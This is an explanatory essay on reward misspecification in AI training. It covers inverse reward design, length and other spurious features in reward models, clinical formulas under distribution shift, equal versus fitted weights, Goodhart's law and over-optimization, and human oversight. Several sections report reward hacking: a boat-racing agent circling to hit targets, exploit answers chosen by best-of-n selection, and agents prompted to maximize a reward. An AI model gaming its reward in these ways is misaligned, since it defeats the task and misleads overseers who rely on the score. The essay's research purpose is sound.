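*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer whose robot has to reach a pot of gold quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward function works on test maps with dirt, grass and targets. Then the robot encounters lava, which she never thought about. If the reward function has no penalty for lava, the route with the highest reward may go straight through it.

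Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior, by their own standards, in the places they have in mind:

P(written reward | intended weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

Here φ lists how much of each feature the robot accumulates on the training maps when it follows the written reward, and β measures the designer's skill. The robot uses this formula to infer the intended weights. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero and the weight on lava doesn't affect the result. The written reward is therefore equally good evidence for a lava weight of −10, 0 or +10.

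A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava can still enter it. Suppose a short route loses 6 points for travel time and crosses two squares of lava, while a detour loses 10 points and crosses none. If the three possible weights are equally likely, their average is 0, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible weights. Under that weight, each lava square loses 10 points, so the short route loses 26 in total and the robot takes the detour.

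In simulated maps that were 5% lava, this cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when a program first sorted each square into a known kind of terrain. The program sometimes labeled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The sorting also made it harder for the cautious robot to work out which rewards the designer might have intended.

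In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed on the training maps. On the new maps, lava registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot could head for the lava if its reward relied on the wrong sensor, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. This is an extreme case of the flat maximum, because when two cues always agree, any division of weight between them works equally well. Past cases therefore can't show which cue to trust if they ever disagree.

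Planning for the worst makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a second, giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases. Their method also assumes that some weighted sum of the robot's features comes close to the intended reward. If the robot recorded only the color of each square, there might be no such sum.

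### What happens to attributes that a reward omits

The designer's robot meets lava by accident, but a system can also break the link between cues itself by taking resources from whatever its reward omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. People's attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100.

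Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, which it is rewarded for, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5, and then falls. The reward is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two are 0, which gives a total of 14.1, less than at the start.

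Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that things can get much worse than this. Their theorem assumes the following:

- More of each attribute is always better for the person, and the reward leaves out at least one of them.
- All the attributes draw on limited resources, and reducing one always frees some for the others.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or unacceptable.
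- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm.
- The system keeps going until its reward is as high as it can be.

Under these assumptions, the person's situation eventually becomes worse than any given level, no matter which attributes the reward includes or how the system pursues it. The recommendation example stops at 14.1 because an amount below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and the theorem's assumptions rule that out.

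The theorem describes where optimization ends, so it can't be used to predict how soon the decline begins or whether a real system would get that far. It also doesn't cover a system that can't affect the attributes its reward omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base one remedy on this exception. If the system holds every omitted attribute constant, every gain in reward is a real gain. But this remedy requires a way to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

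The other remedy is to keep changing the reward so that it covers whatever currently matters most. At the start of the example, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much value through revenue or engagement as through diversity or well-being, so rewarding the first two is right for a while. Once a small amount adds the same value through all four, the designers should stop the system or change its reward. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the system moves in small steps between updates and doesn't waste resources.

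### When length stands in for quality

A learned reward can make up for a missing cue by giving weight to something that usually accompanies it. Suppose again that value is clarity plus accuracy, but that the two are unrelated. The training data record length but not accuracy. Length itself adds no value, but it correlates .6 with accuracy because careful writers tend to include more detail. The fitted reward gives clarity a weight of 1 and length a weight of .6. The table shows the validity of three formulas as the correlation between length and accuracy changes.

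| Correlation of length with accuracy | Clarity alone | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| .6, as in the training data | .71 | .82 | .80 |
| 0 | .71 | .61 | .50 |
| −.6 | .71 | .39 | .20 |

Length improves predictions as long as it stays correlated with quality, so a developer who tests only on similar data has good reason to keep it. Researchers call such a feature spurious. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) found that learned rewards went wrong more often when the data contained irrelevant features, when people made errors in their choices, and when the reward model could not observe everything that mattered.

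Length became the best-known example in chatbots. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that, in experiments on three datasets, training on human feedback relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. But among the six public datasets compared in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the preferred answer was the longer one 59% of the time in Anthropic's helpfulness data and only 34% of the time in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A reward model that learned to favor length from the first dataset would give length the wrong sign on the second.

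Developers have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models could choose between correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems. An older model did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, but it usually chose the correct one after a language model padded it from about 170 words to about 480. Several newer models more often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to eliminate the preference for long answers.

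The five models were also biased against expressions of doubt. Putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by removing a direction from the model's internal numbers before the model computed the score. For length, this was the direction that separated long answers from short ones with the same content. The researchers could not correct a preference for flattery this way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn that suppressing one spurious feature can make training exploit another that correlates with it.

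In other tests, researchers deliberately add a spurious feature. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), they added a misleading prefix at random to 30% of the test answers, good and bad alike, and a standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. Revel and colleagues found a more ordinary example, in which rewriting dialogues in a more positive tone made their reward model disagree with people's choices more often.

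Training on ties is one way to weaken these associations. If people judge a long answer and a short one equally good, training a model to score them equally makes it less likely to reward length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the ties that most reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, since developers can train on only a limited number. Such methods can't add a cue that the data lack, so in the example, even a model that ignored length entirely would do no better than clarity alone.

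### Prediction formulas in new hospitals

Hospitals have more experience with distribution shift than AI developers do, because they often use formulas built elsewhere. Epic, which makes medical records software, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a formula that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an area under the curve of .76 to .83, where .5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the formula on about 27,700 of their hospital's patients and found .63. The formula missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Epic and the researchers may have defined sepsis differently, so differences between patients may not explain the whole gap.

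In *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022), Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues reviewed 70 papers with advice on testing formulas in new settings. A formula may fail because the new patients are sicker or healthier, laboratories or radiologists measure the same thing differently, or medical practice has changed since its developers collected their data. The reviewers therefore treat success on more patients from the original source as only a minimum. They regard a test in a different kind of care, such as a hospital formula in a family doctor's office, as stronger evidence than a test on later patients at the same place.

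Most formulas are never tested and repaired, because researchers keep building new ones instead. Binuya and colleagues count about 60 for breast cancer prognosis and more than 300 for heart disease, many of which use nearly the same cues. *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models* (van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's current state as poor and calls for fewer, better formulas.

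The example of clarity and accuracy shows how much each of three common repairs can achieve. If r has fallen from .6 to 0, the old formula still predicts 1.6 points of value for each point of clarity when the right number is 1. Recalibration rescales the predictions to correct this, but it doesn't change how the formula ranks the answers, so the validity stays at .71. Revision estimates each cue's weight again. That would help if the formula also included length, but it can't help when clarity is the only cue. Extension adds new cues, and here only measuring accuracy would raise the validity above .71. PREDICT, a formula for survival after breast cancer surgery, was extended in this way with a marker of tumor growth and several receptors.

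Before anyone can repair the problem, they have to discover it, which by a common rule of thumb takes data on at least 100 patients who had the outcome and 100 who did not. A hospital that sees few cases of a disease might need years to collect that much data, and its patients may change again in the meantime.

### Do equal weights hold up better?

Equal weights can lose more than fitted ones when conditions change, even though they aren't fitted to old cases and so can't go out of date. This happened in the example with length when the link between length and accuracy broke. Equal weights gave length as much weight as clarity, while the fitted formula gave it only .6 times as much.

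Equal weights do better than fitted weights when the strongest cue fails. If accuracy counted four times as much as clarity, the fitted weights would be 1 for clarity and 2.4 for length. If length then stopped correlating with accuracy, the validity of the fitted formula would drop to .09, compared with .17 for equal weights and .24 for clarity alone. Equal weights therefore protect against relying too much on one cue, but leaving out a cue that is likely to fail is better protection.

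Dawes tested the weights on new cases from the same population, so his comparisons don't show whether equal weights hold up better than fitted ones when the population changes. Equal weights did well in those tests when the samples were too small to fit weights reliably, which is a separate advantage. A direct test would fit weights at one hospital or company and compare them with equal weights at another.

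Liang and colleagues' work on grading text for online shops comes closest to such a test. Learned weights still beat equal weights on tasks left out of the fitting, but they lost most of their lead. All the tasks came from online retail, so the shift was fairly mild.

### Reward models on unfamiliar and reworded inputs

Le and colleagues measured how a larger change affects reward models. They trained a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of three public helpfulness datasets, then tested each model on all three. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher.

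| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

A developer who tested the first model only on HelpSteer3 would expect it to be right about four times in five, but on Anthropic's data it was right about three times in five. Some of the decline may come from differences between the datasets rather than a failure of the model. The datasets have different prompts, writing styles and instructions for judges, and UltraFeedback's preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people. A model that perfectly predicted one group of judges' preferences would still mispredict some of another group's.

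Across all the tests, which also covered harmlessness and a second family of models, reward models were on average 5.2 points less accurate when they were trained on a different dataset from the one they were tested on. But training on a different dataset sometimes worked better. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmlessness, a Llama model trained on RAIL was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% for one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

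Rewording is a cleaner test because it should not change which answer is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in 28 such ways. The correct math solutions in RewardBench always put the final number in a box, and the incorrect ones always put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had been using the box to identify some of the correct answers.

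Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model in the usual way. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of question. Rankings of reward models were also unstable. Of seven models that output a single score, the one that did best on the original test lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. They then added a training penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. On ordinary chat, this reduced the average drop in accuracy across all the changes from 15.3 points to 7.9, though accuracy on the unaltered questions also fell by about 3 points. The training helped even with changes that had little to do with paraphrasing.

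Reward models also have trouble when the request changes which answer is best. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has four answers in different styles to each of 1,097 questions, and a new prompt written to suit each answer. For example, a short, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the precise legal meaning, while a long, casual one suits a workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models ranked the suitable answer above an unsuitable one 70% of the time, and the best result for picking it out of all four was 49%. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of them, so some of the apparent errors may be due to faults in the test.

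*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models scored about 20 points lower on a new version of RewardBench with new prompts written by people. This drop is hard to interpret because the designers also meant the test to be harder.

A reward model that stays accurate under one kind of shift may not under another. Razin and colleagues compared models that have a separate scoring layer with implicit reward models, which compute a score from the probability a language model assigns to the answer. The implicit models were less accurate than the others when the wording changed, but as accurate or more so when the subject changed.

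Reward models for robots often score video of an attempt at a task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that many general-purpose models gave the same video a different verdict when the task was reworded. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, but models trained specifically to judge robots were. *Position* (2026) argues that even specialized models need examples of bad behavior that their training lacks. Three of these models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object, but were close to chance on more complicated ones. On videos of real failures, the predicted reward kept rising as the robot failed.

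### Would people notice the change?

People have an advantage when the new cue is easy to see. Anyone watching the robot approach the lava would stop it, even if they had never seen a robot in lava. People also cope easily with many of the changes that cause reward models to make errors. Few readers would judge a math solution differently because its answer was no longer in a box.

The car parts experiment is the best evidence that this advantage can matter in practice. The merchants' overrides helped when a product's sales were still growing, which is when past sales are least useful for predicting future sales.

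Experience can go out of date too. A doctor who has treated only adults might look for the wrong signs of infection in a newborn, because some signs are reversed in newborns. A doctor who moves from a region where malaria is common to one where it is rare may suspect it too often at first. Both will probably adjust if they soon learn what their patients had. Bail judges can't adjust this way when the defendants they see change, if they never find out what the people they detained would have done.

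People who rate chatbot answers may be in the judge's position. Suppose a rater learned from early chatbots that an answer full of exact figures was usually correct. If newer systems give exact figures whether or not the figures are accurate, relying on that cue will mislead the rater, who may never find out which figures were false. A reward model trained on this rater's choices would learn to rely on the same cue.

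Experts at different hospitals have different experiences, so a change is unlikely to mislead all of them in the same way, whereas a widely used formula makes the same mistake everywhere. But once someone finds the mistake, the developer can correct every copy of the formula at once, while each expert has to unlearn an old habit separately.

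## What changes when a system optimizes the score

An AI system in training searches for whatever behavior scores highest. In Dawes's comparisons, nobody had selected the applicants and patients for high scores. Patients at a new hospital may differ from the ones a formula's developers studied, but not because they are trying to score well on it. The flat maximum makes crude weights fairly safe for ranking an ordinary group of cases, but it gives much less protection when a system searches for the top score.

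### Why the best options conflict

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) compares an applicant with a GRE score of 700 and a GPA of 3.8 to one with 400 and 2.5. Any formula with positive weights ranks the first applicant higher, so pairs like this make different formulas look alike. But a search for the highest score soon discards every dominated option, leaving options that different formulas can rank differently.

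If two of the remaining options differ, each must be better than the other on some cue, or one would dominate. With only two cues, the order from best to worst on one cue is therefore the order from worst to best on the other. So GRE scores and grades can correlate positively among all applicants but negatively among the undominated ones.

This weakens the agreement between the two committees that ranked applicants by X + 2Y and 2X + Y. The correlation between their totals is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r), and the table extends this formula to negative values of r.

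| Correlation between the cues (r) | The two committees' totals | Equal weights and either committee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .80 | .95 |
| −.5 | .50 | .87 |
| −.8 | 0 | .71 |
| −.9 | −.36 | .57 |

Both committees' totals include 1.5(X + Y), but the first adds 0.5(Y − X) and the second subtracts it. When the cues rise and fall together, X + Y varies a lot, so most of the variation in each total comes from the shared term. When a gain on one cue comes with a loss on the other, X + Y hardly varies, so most of the variation comes from the term on which the committees disagree.

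McClelland estimated how negative the correlation usually is by modeling trade-offs between two cues, each running from 0 to 1, with curves of the form xᵃ + yᵃ = 1. If a is 1, the trade-off is a straight line and the correlation is −1. If a is 2, the options lie on a quarter circle and the correlation is −.93. If a is 8, the correlation is still −.73, even though one option scores .92 on both cues, so the choice is easy. For the bullets the Denver police considered, stopping power and avoiding injury correlated at −.98.

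With more cues, the negative correlations are weaker, because the cues can't all move strongly against one another. The average correlation among eight cues can't fall below −.14. But in McClelland's simulations it came close to that limit, and an equally weighted total could then share as little as 3% of its variation with the correct one.

### What the wrong weights cost

Decision researchers noticed this problem in the 1970s, the decade when Dawes and others recommended equal weights. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, credit David Seaver. In 1973, Seaver simulated 1,000 options with five cues. Only 100 of the options were undominated, and among those, nine of the ten correlations between cues were negative. He treated the weights 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1 as correct and compared the resulting totals with those from other weights.

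| Weights compared with the correct ones | Correlation, all 1,000 options | Correlation, 100 undominated options |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | .97 | .96 |
| Equal | .75 | .51 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | .34 | −.16 |

The weights in the first row are very different from the correct ones but put the cues in the same order of importance, and their totals stay close to the correct totals even among undominated options. In further simulations in 1976, Newman, Seaver and Edwards found that equal weights ordered the options poorly in most situations where some cues had strong negative correlations.

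However, a low correlation can make the harm look greater than it is, because someone who needs one good option does not have to rank the others correctly. On McClelland's quarter circle, if the true weights are .75 and .25, equal weights account for only 12% of the variation in value among the undominated options. Yet the option that ranks first under equal weights, which scores .71 on both cues, is worth .71. The best option, which scores .95 and .32, is worth .79. Choosing by equal weights therefore obtains 90% of the possible value, while choosing by the true weights in reverse obtains only 60%.

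Equal weights lose more when the trade-off is nearly a straight line. If a is 1.1, they lose 11% of the possible value when the true weights are .6 and .4, and up to 47% when the true weights are more uneven.

Dawes used the Denver bullets to show how well equal weights can work, but a small change in the weights can change which bullet is selected. McClelland looked at 80 bullets on the two most important cues and found only three that a weighted sum could ever select. The sum selects the least injurious of the three when the weight on stopping power is below .33, a compromise when it is between .33 and .54, and the most powerful when it is higher. Equal weights select the compromise, but raising the weight on stopping power from .50 to .55 would have changed the decision. For someone whose true weight on stopping power was .7, the compromise has only 65% of the value of the most powerful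 bullet.

Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, found that the choice of weights also affected which of 24 cars ranked first. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored the cars on 11 qualities, including fuel economy and crashworthiness, and its weights put a Volvo first. Equal weights put a BMW ahead of the Volvo by 87 points to 86. Under the club's weights, the BMW scored 59 and the Volvo 68, so choosing the BMW would have lost 13% of the Volvo's value.

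Even a high correlation between two sets of totals doesn't guarantee a good choice. Stillwell and Edwards generated random scores for eight imaginary cars, four of which were undominated. For these four, the totals from equal weights correlated .90 with the totals from the buyer's true weights, but a buyer using equal weights would choose the wrong car and lose 17% of the possible value.

McClelland, Stillwell and Edwards suggest asking people only to rank the cues by importance. With five cues, the most important gets a weight of 5, the next gets 4, and so on down to 1. In a study of possible nuclear waste sites, totals from these rank-based weights correlated .99 with totals from the experts' full weights, compared with .86 for equal weights. But when Stillwell and Edwards reanalyzed seven plans for desegregating schools in Los Angeles, every method, including equal weights, picked the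 same plan. These studies treat people's stated weights as correct, so they show how much the weights affect a choice, but not whether anyone was happier with the result.

### How linear rewards lead to extremes

An optimizer can do badly even when its reward includes everything that matters. Suppose a chatbot's answers have a fixed length, with a share x spent on explanation and a share y on examples, so x + y = 1. Readers value both equally, but the first example helps more than the tenth. The true value of an answer is √x + √y, which peaks at 1.41 when the shares are equal.

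A designer who thinks examples matter more writes the reward x + 2y. The chatbot starts with few examples, and training moves it down the rows of the table.

| Explanation (x) | Examples (y) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | .1 | 1.1 | 1.26 |
| .5 | .5 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| .1 | .9 | 1.9 | 1.26 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

As examples (y) replace explanation (x), the reward keeps rising, while the true value rises and then falls below where it started. Each unit of y replaces a unit of x and adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the reward, however many examples the answer already contains. The reward is therefore highest when no explanation is left, an extreme that economists call a corner solution.

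Making the weights closer to equal doesn't help. Weights of .51 and .49 push the chatbot entirely toward the first cue, and reversing them pushes it entirely toward the second, even though the two totals would correlate above .99 on ordinary answers with unrelated cues. With exactly equal weights, every split earns the same reward, so training on that reward doesn't favor the best one.

Optimizing a linear reward leads to a corner only for some trade-offs between cues. On McClelland's quarter circle, each further gain on one cue requires giving up more of the other, so moderate weights select something in between. Corners result when the trade-off is a straight line, or when it bends the other way and compromises are poor on both cues. A designer therefore needs to know the shape of the trade-off as well as the importance of each cue.

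### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually state it as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." In AI training, the result is over-optimization.

Random error alone isn't enough to make quality fall when a system optimizes the score. Suppose true value varies across answers with a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds independent error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, choosing higher-scoring answers keeps raising true value, on average by half as much as the score.

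Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and earns a score of 10 although its true value is −5. The score still has a validity of about .65 on randomly chosen answers, which is higher than most of the formulas in Dawes's comparisons. The table shows what happens when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

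| Answers generated | Chance that the chosen answer is an exploit | Average true value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.3 |

The score has the same validity in every row. More selection helps until it starts picking answers that exploit the score's flaw. A test on a few hundred random answers would probably include none of these.

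Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could score any answer, and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

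They measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original language model by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When they generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the gain in true score was close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and is gone when d reaches 5. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with the logarithm of d inside the parentheses. Larger reward models and more training comparisons allowed more improvement before the decline. But since the "true" score also came from a model, the experiment could not show how often human raters would have agreed that the later answers were worse.

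More recently, Yuan and colleagues' general-purpose reward model did far more damage when used in training than when used to choose among finished answers, as we would expect from the example of rare exploits.

### When three parts of a reward change weight

Over-optimization can also happen when a person writes the reward. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described a boat-racing game in which a system earned points for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again. It scored about 20% higher than human players without finishing the race.

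In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flowcharts. A program marked each chart on 38 measures of whether it followed the rules of the notation, how easy it was to read, and how well it matched a reference chart. The hand-designed reward was a weighted average of the scores for these three qualities, or −1 if the chart was invalid. The table shows the results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after preliminary training on example charts.

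| Weights on rules, readability and match | Rules | Readability | Match | Valid charts out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | .93 | .93 | .59 | 102 |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | .66 | .88 | .55 | 82 |
| 1 : 3 : 1 | .87 | .81 | .59 | 82 |
| 1 : 1 : 3 | .80 | .82 | .56 | 38 |

Tripling the weight on a quality lowered the model's score on that quality every time. With extra weight on the rules, the model collapsed into producing charts that resembled one another and broke many of those rules.

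Over-optimization probably doesn't explain this result, even though it looks like Goodhart's law. Scored with the 3 : 1 : 1 reward, valid charts from the model trained with equal weights would average .86, while valid charts from the model trained on the 3 : 1 : 1 reward averaged .68. Training on that reward had therefore failed to find behavior that would score much higher on it. Rombach and colleagues suggest that heavy weight on one quality left too little difference between the charts that training compared, so the model had little to learn from.

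Luck may also have contributed. Rombach and colleagues trained Llama with a second, mathematically identical version of the equal-weight reward, and the model scored .87 on the rules instead of .93. Without the preliminary training, the two versions produced scores of .84 and .66, and putting the most weight on matching the reference produced the highest score, .87. These results weaken their recommendation to use equal weights by default. Developers also can't assume that a moderate change in weights will have a moderate effect on training.

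The larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, responded more predictably in some cases. Extra weight on readability raised its readability score from .92 to .95 and lowered its rules score from .89 to .81. When Rombach and colleagues kept equal weights but removed the penalty for invalid charts, Qwen produced nearly the same simple chart for every description. Simple charts are easy to read, so the readability score rose to .96, but the rules score fell to .75.

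### Telling an agent to maximize its reward

A system may not need any training to pursue a reward at the expense of the task. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov et al., 2026) tested eight language models as agents on 10 data analysis problems. Each agent built a prediction program and received feedback as it worked. A hand-set reward weighted predictive performance at 55%, planning at 15%, and a checklist of good coding practices at 30%. The researchers judged the finished program on data the agent never saw, using a scale where 0 is a trivial solution and 1 is a strong reference solution.

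With ordinary instructions, the agents averaged .754 on the hidden data. When they were told to maximize the reward, it rose by only .003 and quality fell by .050. When they were also told the criteria, the reward rose by .014 and quality fell by .039. In a more extreme test, the researchers told agents to care only about the reward and deliberately not solve the task, and both the reward and quality fell.

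Changing the reward's weights made little difference. Tsymbalov and colleagues tried 15 sets of weights with one language model, and average quality ranged from .496 to .550, compared with .521 for the original weights. None of the differences was statistically significant. This fits the flat maximum, since the agents only received feedback and were not trained to maximize the score. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out effects as large as the losses from the reward-maximizing prompts.

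### Remedies in training and their limits

Developers most often try to prevent over-optimization by limiting how far training can move a system from its starting model. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a number λ times a measure of how much the system's probabilities have changed. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, explain that the best possible system under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

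(its original probability) × e^(reward/λ).

Suppose exploits make up 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's answers and score 10 points higher than all the others. The next table shows how common exploits become and how strongly the system can favor an honest one-point improvement under the penalty.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Exploits among the answers | Increase in the odds of an answer that is one point better |
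|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 13% | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 96% | 2.7 times |

A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps exploits rare but also prevents most of the improvement the developer wanted, because it treats good and bad changes alike. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. It worked much like stopping training early, and a developer who can't measure the true score doesn't know when to stop.

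Another remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that if one overrates an answer, the others will not. Wang and colleagues calculate how much this helps when every model is equally good and the task is to choose between two answers. In one case covered by their formula, a single model is right 84% of the time, and four models combined are right 98% of the time if their errors are unrelated. With a correlation of .5 between their errors, four models are right only 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above about 92%. Reward models trained on the same raters' choices are likely to share errors, such as a preference for confident answers.

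Designers can also change the shape of the reward so that the first gains on each cue count more than later ones. In the chatbot example, suppose the designer still wrongly gives examples twice the weight of explanation but writes the reward as √x + 2√y. The chatbot then spends 20% of the answer on explanation and 80% on examples, for a true value of 1.34. That is 95% of the best possible value, compared with 71% when the whole answer is examples, so the exact weights again matter much less.

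A cap works in a similar way. If explanation and examples each stop earning reward beyond 60% of the answer, the chatbot stops at 60% examples and the true value is 1.41, almost the maximum. With a 90% cap, the true value is only 1.26. Caps also limit how much a system can gain from one badly measured cue, which may be why limiting the marks on each criterion helped when Fan and colleagues trained a model to write. But even with a cap, a system that has learned to fake the cue can earn the same reward as one that has improved, and a cap doesn't add anything the reward has left out.

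Developers can correct the reward itself by collecting new judgments of the system's current answers and retraining the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. This works partly because optimization makes flaws easier to find. If exploits make up 1 in 1,000 answers, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Once training has raised their share to 13%, another sample of 100 will contain about 13.

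Wang and colleagues use a small number of fresh labels to set the weights in an ensemble of reward models. They generate several answers to each question, find out how good each answer really is, and adjust the weights so that the answers the ensemble favors are as good as possible. A reward model can get a negative weight if its preferences are usually wrong. They report that this made the system more robust to reward hacking on picture questions and math problems without making it worse at the tasks.

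Those problems have correct answers that a program can check. For medical advice or a long research report, the new labels have to come from people or other models, and they may miss the same flaws as before.

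## What this means for human oversight

Most remedies for a flawed score need people to add a missing cue, correct a weight or judge new answers. In the usual form of human oversight, one person instead reviews the model's output and accepts or rejects it. That person must then combine the evidence, which is the task that formulas most reliably do better than people.

### Who should do each job

People should choose the cues and decide what the score is meant to predict. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a commercial program for finding patients who needed extra care. The program used past spending on health care as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it picked too few Black patients. In a simulation, switching to a direct measure of illness raised the Black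 share of the patients picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. To find the mistake, someone had to ask what the program was predicting. The program was good at what its developers had trained it to do, so a test of its accuracy would not have exposed the mistake, and neither would a doctor reviewing one patient at a time.

Experts can score the cues, and so can machines if someone checks a sample of their scores against an expert's. Mu and colleagues' graders varied so widely in accuracy that nobody should assume a given one is good enough.

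People should decide whether each cue raises or lowers the score and roughly how the cues rank in importance. A regression should set the exact weights only when there are plenty of past outcomes to fit. If a system will be trained on the total score, someone also has to check the weights against the behavior they produce, since optimization can turn a small error in a weight into a large error in behavior.

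A fixed rule should then combine the scores and apply any vetoes. The evidence for this is strong in hiring but weaker for AI outputs, where Gunjal and colleagues' language model did better when it combined the criteria itself than when a fixed rule did. People can check the rule by examining its results over many cases. Redoing each case by hand would bring back the inconsistency the rule removes.

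### The Denver bullets as a model

The 1974 dispute over Denver police bullets ended with this division of labor. The police chief wanted hollow-point bullets because the round-nosed ones too often left an attacker able to fire back. Opponents said hollow-points were just outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, and a ban was proposed (Denver Public Library, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police*, 1974). According to Dawes, the debate was at first about particular bullets, so officials were judging ballistics and ballistics experts were setting policy, which both did poorly.

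Hammond and Adelman gave the officials and the ballistics experts separate roles. The officials chose the three cues (stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders), and the experts scored each bullet on them. Hammond and Adelman then combined the scores with equal weights.

The scores showed that a bullet that stops people better doesn't have to injure them more. Stopping power depends mostly on the width of the entry wound, while injury and danger to bystanders depend on how deeply the bullet penetrates. The winning bullet was less likely to cause injury than either the old round-nosed bullet or the hollow-point the chief had recommended.

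It also beat the old bullet on all three cues, so neither side had to give up anything it cared about, which made agreement much easier than usual. The scores had already ruled out most of the choices, leaving only eight undominated bullets. The experts could score a bullet from its physical effects without waiting for years of shootings. A bullet also doesn't change in response to its score, whereas a language model in training does, which is how over-optimization begins.

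Even here, equal weights were less neutral than they looked. The scores for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting them and stopping power equally gave about two-thirds of the weight to avoiding harm and one-third to stopping power. In McClelland's analysis of the bullets, the best choice switches from a compromise bullet to the least injurious one at almost exactly that point. If the officials had listed harm as a single cue, stopping power would have had half the weight. People who check a formula should therefore look for cues that largely duplicate each other.

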